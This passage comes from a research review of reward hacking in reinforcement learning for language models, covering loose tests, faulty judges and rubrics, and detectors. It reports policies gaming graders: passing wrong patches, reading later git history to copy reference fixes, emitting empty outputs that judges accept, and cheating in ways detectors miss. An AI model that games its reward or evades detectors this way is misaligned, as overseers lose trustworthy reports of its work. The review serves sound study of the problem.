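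In one of these tasks, an image library crashed when asked to invert a black-and-white picture. The only test that decided the reward called the function and ignored what it returned, so a patch that returned the picture unchanged received the full reward. The agent also wrote correct patches that differed from the reference fix, and found 3,143 tasks (17.6%) whose tests were too strict. In one, the issue was about an option missing from a program's help message. A patch that added the option earned no reward, because the test also required an internal function to return the message instead of printing it.

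These counts depend on the agent's judgment of which patches were wrong and on its report of what it ran. When the same model later tried to strengthen the 5,351 loose suites, it reclassified 281 as not weak and strengthened 4,909 of the others. Every new suite had to accept the reference fix and reject the old code, and each added check had to follow from the issue or from the project's established behavior.

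Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, twice on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. The model worked as an agent, running commands and editing files for up to 100 turns per task. They then measured how often each version solved 483 SWE-bench Verified problems.

The version trained on strengthened tests scored higher than the version trained on the original tests at every step where the two were compared. It reached 59.1% at step 200, while the other version reached at most 55.5% through step 350. By step 250, however, it had passed all eight attempts in a group on 29.0% of its training tasks, compared with 40.9% for the other version.

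That difference amounts to about 580 tasks. Liu and colleagues treat it as an estimate of how much of the apparent mastery was false, but they caution that the two policies had learned from different rewards, so this isn't a regrading of the same patches. In another experiment, a policy trained on a filtered set of tasks did better on held-out problems than one trained on an unfiltered set, and this time the better policy had mastered more of its training tasks (35.3% against 23.8%). The number of mastered tasks is therefore a poor guide to which policy has learned more.

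Nobody checked whether the experiment's new tests rejected a wrong patch that the old tests had accepted, except in a later trial on 20 tasks. On 114 of the 4,909 strengthened tasks, the added tests never became part of the reward. Ineffective or unused tests would tend to shrink the benefit, so they don't explain the lead. The lead might be due to chance, because this comparison used a single training run per arm.

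### Another comparison on large projects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, with three seeds and a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. They used 512 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug fixes and feature requests, after an audit removed or repaired tasks whose tests rejected correct fixes.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then looked for errors in 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that worked in both the old code and the reference fix. By this strict rule, 26.1% were wrong. They turned the scripts into 493 new tests on 143 of the tasks, and dropped any test that failed a passing patch they had not confirmed as wrong.

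Each run lasted 80 steps, and they evaluated the saved model that did best on 100 separate development tasks. Averaged over the three seeds, the model trained with the new tests scored 0.1 points lower on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. Both differences were well within the variation between seeds. On the 143 strengthened tasks, its training reward was about 13 points lower.

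To find out whether the policy had changed, Zhang, Xu and colleagues used the new tests to grade patches from the policy trained without them. Its reward fell by about as much as it had when the new tests were used in training. In the two seeds they could check, training with the new tests raised the pass rate on those tests by only 0.4 and 1.8 points. So the lower reward came almost entirely from stricter grading, and the policy barely learned to avoid the errors that were no longer rewarded. The Arctic-SWE comparison did not include this regrading check.

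However, the new tests changed the reward for only about 7% of the passing patches in a sample from training. Of the sampled patches, 29% were wrong, and the new tests caught a quarter of those. The held-out benchmarks also accept some wrong patches, so their scores can't show whether the policy wrote fewer of them.

Tests that reject correct fixes may have mattered more in this setting than tests that accept incorrect ones. Training on the audited tasks without the new tests produced scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on a sample of the original tasks of equal size and similar difficulty. But the two sets shared only 314 of their 512 tasks, so the tests weren't the only difference. The audit also removed most of the overly strict tests it found, while the new tests caught only a quarter of the incorrect fixes that had been accepted.

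### Existing mistakes and learned exploits

Chuyifei Zhang concludes that the loose MBPP tests selected mistakes the models already made, and that training didn't teach them new ones. The evidence is exploratory, except for the preregistered finding that the disputed share did not grow. That share was already at its long-run level in the first training steps.

The most direct evidence comes from the models before training. Zhang sampled new programs from them and kept those that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Eleven types of mistake recurred in the experiment, and for nine of them, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the disputed passes from training. The mistakes also stayed varied, and the 55 confirmed errors in the largest group were all different programs. A search found no code written to recognize the tests.

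Training could often have reinforced these mistakes. In 12% to 14% of the GRPO groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was disputed, so disputed passes received all of the positive advantage. In groups that also contained correct programs, both kinds earned the same reward. Under the replicator dynamics that Rad and colleagues analyze, the ratio between equally rewarded outputs would stay the same, which fits the flat share. Zhang also compared the probabilities that the DeepSeek and Llama models gave to disputed and correct programs of similar length, and could not detect that training had favored the disputed ones.

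The SWE-Gym experiment supports the same conclusion with a larger model and longer tasks. In the version trained without the new tests, about 19% of passing patches on the 143 tasks would have failed those tests, and this share stayed level throughout training.

The result is very different when an exploit earns more reward than honest work. Many training tasks for coding agents come with the project's full history, including the later commit with the reference fix. In one run, Liu and colleagues left this history in place while training a 9-billion-parameter model. The share of attempts that included commands to access later history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The exploit raised average reward by 0.30, and Liu and colleagues now delete the history before training.

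Even this exploit started as something the model did occasionally, so selection and learning are hard to separate completely. The important difference is probably that looking up the answer is a single habit that works on nearly every task and succeeds more often than an honest attempt, while each MBPP mistake helps on only one problem and at best earns the same reward as a correct program. Training didn't amplify mistakes on MBPP, but that is weak evidence about exploits that work across many tasks.

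### Programming contest problems

Several other groups have made similar comparisons with contest problems, where the model writes one complete program without exploring a project. Contest statements usually specify the required output exactly, so stronger tests are less likely to require a detail that the statement doesn't mention.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, collected programs that passed some of a problem's tests and failed others. They had a language model write new tests to expose the errors, and kept tests that caught different sets of wrong programs. They then trained Qwen3-32B with pass/fail rewards on either the original tests or the new ones, using about 40 tests per problem in both cases. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests, the model scored 65.41 with the original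 tests and 67.84 with the new ones.

Two simpler ways of writing tests gave scores of 65.25 and 65.75 with the same number of tests, so the gain depended on which errors the tests could catch. It also depended on removing invalid tests. When Zhang, Yan and colleagues skipped checking whether each test's input was allowed, the score fell to 66.02, erasing three quarters of the gain. Each figure is a single score with no measure of variation between runs, so the smaller differences could be noise.

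In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 contest problems for 10,000 steps, roughly 30 passes through the problems. When the reward depended only on correctness, the model solved 43.5% of held-out problems after training with the original tests and 46.9% after training with a larger set of tests. The added tests included very large inputs, and the held-out problems used tests made in the same way, so part of the gain may come from practice with that kind of test.

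Two papers also report benefits from better tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise, and found that better tests improved results on LiveCodeBench. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) found more sustained improvement on medium and hard problems, although its two arms also ran programs in different sandboxes (isolated execution environments).

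### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The three experiments outside programming contests differ in many ways at once:

| | MBPP | Arctic-SWE | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | write a short function | fix a project as an agent | fix a project as an agent |
| Parameters | 1 to 1.5 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
| Training tasks | 250 | 4,889 | 512 |
| Tasks with known loose tests | 77 flagged by the audit | all | 143 given new tests |
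| Training steps | 400, with some runs of 800 | at least 350 | 80 |
| Seeds per arm | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Held-out gain from stronger tests | 0.20 points | at least 3.6 points at step 200 | −0.1 and +1.1 points |

Long tasks and agentic exploration give a policy more ways to find gaps in the tests, but neither is enough to produce a measurable benefit from stronger tests, since the SWE-Gym experiment had both and showed no clear gain. Neither seems necessary, since the contest experiments showed gains without exploration. Both factors may still contribute, because the SWE-Gym tests changed too few rewards to rule this out.

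The effect of model size is harder to judge. The 9-billion-parameter model showed no clear gain, so a larger model doesn't guarantee one. But all the measured gains came from models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and only the MBPP experiment used smaller models. Stronger tests might start to matter somewhere above 1.5 billion parameters. Training one family of models at several sizes on the same tasks would test this.

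The number of training steps doesn't explain the contrast between MBPP and Arctic-SWE. The gain in Arctic-SWE was visible by step 200, while the disputed share on MBPP stayed flat for 400 steps, and for 800 in the longer DeepSeek runs. Training length could matter more in the SWE-Gym study, where the difference between audited and original tasks appeared only after step 40, so 80 steps may have been too few to reveal a slower effect of the new tests.

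The 3.6-point lead in Arctic-SWE could plausibly be due to chance. In the SWE-Gym study, scores on SWE-bench Verified had standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.1 points between seeds. If the Arctic-SWE runs varied as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 to 3.0 points, so the lead would be only 1.2 to 2.5 standard deviations. The lead held at every step, but this is weaker evidence than a lead across separate runs, because all the scores for an arm come from the same run. Repeated runs of each arm would be needed to determine whether the lead is due to chance.

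Zhang, Xu and colleagues point to another difference, the share of tasks with loose tests. Liu and colleagues trained only on tasks whose tests they had found to be loose, so their repairs could affect far more of the reward. If this explains the result, the gain should shrink when tasks with already sound tests are added, but nobody has tried this.

Arctic-SWE also stops training on a task once all eight attempts in a group pass. A loose test can therefore reward a wrong patch and then remove the task before the model has learned to solve it. The descriptions of the MBPP and SWE-Gym experiments mention no such rule. Rerunning the Arctic-SWE comparison with every task kept in training would show how much of the 3.6-point lead comes from better rewards and how much from keeping tasks that the loose tests removed.

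## Training experiments with judges, rubrics and detectors

The loose MBPP tests rewarded each wrong program on only one problem. But if a judge mistakenly passes any answer with a certain style or opening, a policy can use that style or opening to earn reward on every prompt.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic grader

Egashira and colleagues designed graders with known errors, so they could track true accuracy as well as reward. Two models had to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The correct grader compared the final number with the right answer. Each altered grader also passed one kind of wrong answer, such as any that contained a chosen word. These are the models' accuracies after training:

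| Wrong answers that the grader passes | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| half of them, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| those within 10% of the right answer | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| those containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| those containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models had solved 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums. The grader treated "Certainly" and "python" identically, but only "python" came with a harmful habit. With "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly and put the word at the start. With "python", they wrote something that looked like code, followed by an arbitrary number.

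The reward saturated because near misses passed. By about step 50, almost every wrong answer fell within the tolerance, so nearly every output earned full reward. GRPO then had little to learn from, and accuracy leveled off.

Egashira and colleagues describe the link between a phrase and correct work by its conditional advantage:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A^*_i$$

S is the set of outputs that contain the phrase, and A* is the advantage that a correct grader would give. C is positive if outputs with the phrase are correct more often than others. To test this measure, they trained 51 models, each with a grader that passed any output containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the results show the pattern:

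| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with correct work became more common, and accuracy then leveled off. A common phrase associated with wrong answers made the model collapse into repeating the prompt. A rarer phrase associated with wrong answers disappeared because correct outputs without it also earned reward and were frequent enough for training to favor them. The "python" error had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model because that model never wrote the word.

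A grader error must also reward wrong answers reliably for the policy to exploit it. When wrong answers containing "python" passed only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the error and learned almost as well as with the correct grader, probably because a wrong answer with the word then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct answer always earned 1. At 100%, both earned 1, and the word was easier to produce than the right number.

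Accepting fewer wrong answers can even lower accuracy. Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range. Accuracy ended lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the reward pushed every answer in the same direction.

Using the correct grader on one step in ten restored most of the accuracy that models had lost when they leveled off. Preventing the "python" collapse required the correct grader on every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the rewarded pattern and learned to combine it with correct work.

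### Collapse under yes/no judges

Real judges can have such errors without anyone planting them. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, a language model judge gave yes/no verdicts on answers to mathematics problems. Five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs, and the collapse was locked in within about 170 steps. In another experiment, 94% of a policy's outputs became the same content-free phrase. Once every output in a group is empty and passes, GRPO has no signal to move the policy away from empty outputs.

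Retraining the first judge to reject such outputs prevented all eight collapses that accepted errors had caused on two datasets. A new search still found content-free outputs that the retrained judges passed 9% to 31% of the time.

A judge's overall accuracy predicts these outcomes only roughly. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left the policy worse than it started, while judges with at least 92% improved it. But one grader far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker raised the policy's final score by only 0.8 points. Training with a checklist judge also produced better policies than training with specialized reward models that had scored higher than it on a standard accuracy test.

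A better training judge may not prevent reward hacking. In one set of experiments, policies learned to exploit judges that gave verdicts without reasoning first, whatever the judge's size. When the training judge did reason, the policy's outputs fooled both that judge and the stronger one used for evaluation. They also won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence of quality if both judges can make the same mistake.

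### Guessing on multiple-choice questions

A grader that judges the final answer correctly can still reward bad work. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, point out that a model can earn full reward by guessing in tasks with few possible answers. With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, so a group of eight guesses contains at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%. If exactly one is right, its advantage is +2.65, however poor the reasoning behind it.

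A model trained on 1,000 questions from AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic problems, became much more accurate on those questions, while its accuracy on test questions stagnated. Luck alone wouldn't favor one answer option across many questions, but a policy can learn which option is most common in the training set. It may also memorize answers if it sees the same questions repeatedly.

More reward levels for the final answer wouldn't help here, since the answer can only be right or wrong. The grader would have to check the reasoning, or the task would have to make guessing harder, for example by having the model answer in its own words.

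### A weak and a strong rubric judge

Rubrics divide a judge's task into smaller decisions, but a policy can still exploit mistakes in each one. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field they compared two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers but did not affect training. On answers from Qwen before training, GPT-4o-mini matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92% in both fields.

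Every 25 steps, they checked which criteria the training judge had started to pass and how many of those the panel rejected. Their exploitation rate is

$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,U_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

where w is a criterion's weight, N_t is 1 if the training judge passes the criterion now but failed it 25 steps earlier, and U_t is 1 if all three panel judges reject it. The sums run over all criteria and test prompts. Suppose an answer about iron tablets newly gets credit for naming stomach side effects (weight 5) and for saying when to see a doctor (weight 3). If the whole panel rejects only the second, the rate for that answer is 3/8 = 37.5%.

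| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, showed about the same increase as the 7-billion-parameter policy.

The rate can rise even if the policy exploits the judge no more often, because genuine improvements may become rarer while mistaken credits continue at the same pace. Scores on HealthBench, an outside test, show that progress did stop under the weak judge. The medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

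The weak judge's score kept rising, so it didn't show when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a three-judge panel. They sampled answers with the rubric in the prompt, then compared the probabilities the policy gave those answers with and without the rubric. The closer these probabilities are, the more the policy already writes as if it had seen the rubric. Within each run, this measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. It peaked within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, even when the training judge's score was still rising.

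### Criteria passed when an answer meets only part

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the training judge was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and another model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented:

| The judge's mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| passing a compound criterion when the answer meets only part of it | 36.0% | The criterion requires rest, fluids and a doctor's visit. The answer recommends only rest and fluids. |
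| crediting something the answer implies but doesn't state | 34.6% | The criterion asks why a patient should avoid a drug. The answer only says to avoid it. |
| accepting the right topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a particular dose. The answer discusses dosing in general. |

A yes/no verdict on a criterion with several parts can't record partial success. The judge was instructed to fail partial answers but often passed them. A partial answer then gets the same score as a complete one, so adding the missing part doesn't increase the policy's reward on that criterion.

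Splitting the criterion into three, or allowing partial credit, could separate those answers. Either change would probably help less with the other two types of mistake, where the judge misreads the answer or the requirement. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges and throughout training. The strong judge therefore made fewer mistakes of each type, but still made some of all three.

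### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Even when judges apply a rubric well, the rubric can favor the worse answer. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical policy trained by the strong judge. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, help explain why:

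| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so the policy learned to include more. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The share of inclusion criteria that answers met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria met for correctness and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers made more factual claims, including more false ones, but few criteria deducted points for mistakes or padding.

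A finer scale for each criterion wouldn't change the incentive to include more. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test the obvious remedy of giving more weight to accuracy and brevity. Using a stronger judge limited the damage. In medicine, GPT-5.4's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

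The panel's preference for the original model also depends on the instructions given to the judges. The prompt without the rubric told them to look for padding and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. Many readers would agree with that standard, but no human judges compared these answers. Each configuration had only one training run.

### Judge biases planted in a rubric reward

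In real training, it's hard to tell which of a judge's preferences a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding one known preference at a time:

$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} + 0.5\,b$$

Here b is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a particular format, blessing phrases and self-praise. Training Qwen3-4B with each feature, separately on instruction-following tasks and on health questions, made eight runs.

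The policy exploited the bonus in six runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never exploited the bonus for blessing phrases in instruction-following tasks or for the special format in health answers, perhaps because those features were too rare there for it to find.

Exploitation began sooner when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers early in training. Wang, Hao and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if good answers have the feature more often than other answers do. In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words (odds ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86) and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). The health runs showed the same order. There were only six runs, but the result agrees with the arithmetic experiments, where phrases associated with correct work spread even if they started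 out fairly rare.

All six policies did worse on the test for their own field than a policy trained without the bonus:

| Training | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| no bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| bonus for format | 27.3 | not exploited |
| bonus for blessing phrases | not exploited | 43.2 |

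Two of the health policies still ended slightly above the original model, so a policy can exploit a judge and improve at the task in the same run. The harm here comes from a bonus rather than from ties, because an answer with the feature earns more than an equally good answer without it. Scoring the rest of the answer more finely would not remove that bonus.

### Removing criteria at random

A policy that trains longer against the same rubric has more time to find such shortcuts. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from other benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while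 the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each step. All answers in a group face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria removed | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
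|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores but slowed the decline that followed. On ResearchQA, a set of science questions, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points with none removed. Smaller models also benefited in most settings, though each result comes from a single run.

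The mathematics suggests why shortcuts might suffer most. Let δ_k be an answer's verdict on criterion k (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict. Before normalization, the answer's advantage is the sum of w_kδ_k. If each criterion drops out independently with probability f, then

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With f = 0.5, both have a mean advantage of 2, but the variance is 4 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the first answer's reward is less reliable. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established explanation.

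Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method, because one copy can keep rewarding a shortcut after another is removed. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raised the stronger judge's scores further at every model size.

Dropout makes each step's reward coarser, because five equally weighted criteria allow only six totals, while ten allow 11. Training with half the criteria still gave better results, which suggests that too few reward levels were not the main problem in these runs. Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group. This approach averaged 27.0% on HealthBench-Hard over steps 400 to 600, below the 28.2% for the unchanged rubric. Criteria that separate answers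 well may include the ones the policy is learning to exploit.

### Rubrics that models write

Developers often have language models write the rubrics because expert ones are expensive. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested such rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asks for a single definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no trials that tested whether it prevents infection. The generated rubric gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials showed that the drug doesn't work. An answer written to fit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that the evidence doesn't establish a probability scored 36.

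Qin, Xie and colleagues had one model write a rubric and another write an answer to get the highest score from it. They counted the rubric as exploited if that answer made claims the evidence didn't support and still tied or beat the honest answer's score. Rubrics from 11 models were exploited on 8% to 26% of 150 questions. On 45 harder questions, they were exploited at least 36% of the time, while rubrics based on a careful statement of what the evidence allowed were never exploited.

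These rates depend heavily on the checker used to decide which claims lack support. With the same rubrics, answers and scores, three versions of the checker gave failure rates of 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6%. The experiment shows that high-scoring bad answers exist and that a capable model can find them, but it involved no training, and a policy might not find them during training.

Searching for poor answers that get full marks can improve a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model looked for such answers and another revised the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. A rubric for a question about the capital of France, for example, might check for "Paris" but not penalize a claim that the city is in Asia. Unlike a longer scale, these revisions add checks for properties that the original rubric missed. The revised rubrics identified the better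 of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt. Training with the revised rubrics also produced the best policy in 13 of 15 comparisons.

### Detectors in the reward

The simplest way to train with a detector is to subtract reward when it flags an output. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this penalty eliminated the cheating their detector could recognize, but on about 26% of outputs the policy still cheated in ways the detector missed.

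The researchers got better results by keeping the detector out of the reward. They added two sets of new parameters to Qwen3-8B and used flagged outputs to update only one set, which they deleted after training. Cheating fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before in a version of the task that didn't allow cheating. When they used every output to update both sets and then deleted the same one, the model still cheated in about 22% of outputs, so the improvement came from separating the updates. Evading the detector earns no reward in this method, so the model has no direct incentive to do it.

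A detector can also lower an output's advantage instead of its reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that scored outputs by a pattern in the model's internal activations and lowered the advantage of high-scoring ones. The share of cheating outputs fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems the model truly solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The detector gave a graded score instead of a yes/no flag, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the grading.

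Wang, Pham and colleagues used their detector to choose examples for fine-tuning. The detector examines how each answer would change the model's parameters, sorts the answers into two clusters, and uses 16 labeled examples from each to decide which cluster contains the reward hacking. On multiple-choice logic questions, it scored about 80% on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, compared with about 40% for a language model that read the reasoning. Fine-tuning on the answers that passed the detector reduced reward hacking and improved performance on the real task.

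### Why an error rate can mislead

Across the 58 studies in their survey, Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error a grader makes matters more than how often it errs:

| Kind of error | Usual effect on training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| random | slower learning, sometimes lower final accuracy | Qwen's accuracy at arithmetic fell from 85.6% to 82.2% when half of all wrong answers passed. |
| a wrong output that the policy can learn to produce | accuracy levels off or collapses | Qwen's accuracy fell to 0.6% when wrong answers containing one word passed. |
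| a consistent error that the policy can't exploit | little change or a gradual loss | Wrong answer keys cost 1.5 points when they affected 10% of questions and 9.8 points when they affected all of them. |
| rejection of correct outputs | slower learning and a lower final score | Repairing the errors raised a mathematics score from 51.8 to 54.5. |

The rate still matters within each kind, as the wrong answer keys show. But a rate measured before training gives little information about errors that the policy can learn to repeat.

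The same grader can also be safe for one model and harmful to another. In one experiment, six models first learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance leveled off.

The survey's conclusion is based on a narrow set of experiments. Its distinction between random and systematic errors comes from Egashira and colleagues, and 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. Some Qwen results are hard to interpret because random rewards raised one model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi also found no training studies of graders for agents, so their survey leaves out the Arctic-SWE and SWE-Gym comparisons. They recommend measuring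 a grader's errors on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, and testing separately for wrong outputs it accepts and correct outputs it rejects.

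## What happens when most outputs already earn full marks

By the end of a successful training run, a policy passes most of its attempts, and GRPO has few failures left to learn from. If each attempt at a prompt passes independently with probability p, then all G attempts in a group get the same pass/fail reward with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The first term is the chance that the outputs all pass, and the second is the chance that they all fail. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to explain why very easy and very hard prompts both waste computation.

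| Pass rate | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 | Average signal, relative to its peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 20% |
| 0.999 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 6% |

When every output in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero. Doubling the group size makes such groups much less common at a pass rate of 0.9 but only slightly less common at 0.99, and it doubles the number of outputs to sample.

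The last column follows from an analysis in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). If a fraction p of the outputs in a large group pass, each passing output has an advantage of (1 − p)/σ, where σ = √(p(1 − p)). The passing outputs' combined weight in the update is then p(1 − p)/σ = σ, and the failing outputs have equal weight in the opposite direction. Both weights approach zero as p approaches 1.

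Saturation also weakens the main reward's effect on accepted errors. The equation Moya and colleagues derived for the hacked share contains the factor p(1 − p), which at a pass rate of 0.99 is only 4% of its value at 0.5. If 15% of passing outputs are wrong when the reward saturates, the reward does little to raise or lower that share afterward, so any large change must have another cause.

### What still moves the policy

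Developers often add a small reward for short answers or correct formatting. In a group where every answer is correct, GRPO gives that small reward as much influence as the main reward had before. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, show why. Let λ_c be the weight on correctness and λ_ℓ the weight on a length reward r_ℓ. Each correct answer earns λ_c + λ_ℓ r_ℓ. Subtracting the group mean removes λ_c, and dividing by the standard deviation removes λ_ℓ:

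$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_\ell\,(r_{\ell,i}-\mu_\ell)}{\lambda_\ell\,\sigma_\ell} = \frac{r_{\ell,i}-\mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

If four of eight correct answers earn a brevity bonus of 0.01, those four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1, the same as if the other four had failed. Cutting the bonus to 0.001 leaves the advantages almost unchanged.

Nearly uniform groups have a milder version of this problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when 15 of 16 answers are correct, a correct answer of above-average length can get a negative advantage. The mean reward is then about 0.94 before any length penalty, so a correct answer falls below the mean if its penalty is about 0.06 larger than average. If only eight answers were correct, its penalty would have to be about 0.5 larger than average.

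A brevity bonus could also favor accepted errors. In the median example, suppose all eight programs pass, but two are shorter because they just return the middle element and have no code for even-length lists. If only those two get a bonus of 0.01, their advantage is +1.73 and the correct programs' is −0.58. Without the bonus, all eight advantages would be zero. The experiments on length rewards described here didn't count accepted errors, so this route to reward hacking is plausible but untested.

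Rewarding short answers can badly damage accuracy. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO on a combined reward for correctness and brevity. Its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 47.8% to 33.2%, while its answers shrank from 2,212 tokens to 834.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, gave Qwen3-1.7B a brevity bonus of up to 0.3, but only for correct answers. Before training, the model solved 88.8% of MATH-500 problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. After 1,200 steps, one run solved 84.4% with an average of 2,255 tokens, while a second run with a different random seed fell to 59.6% with 591 tokens. Three more runs, which also applied a length term to wrong answers, ended between 61.8% and 66.2%.

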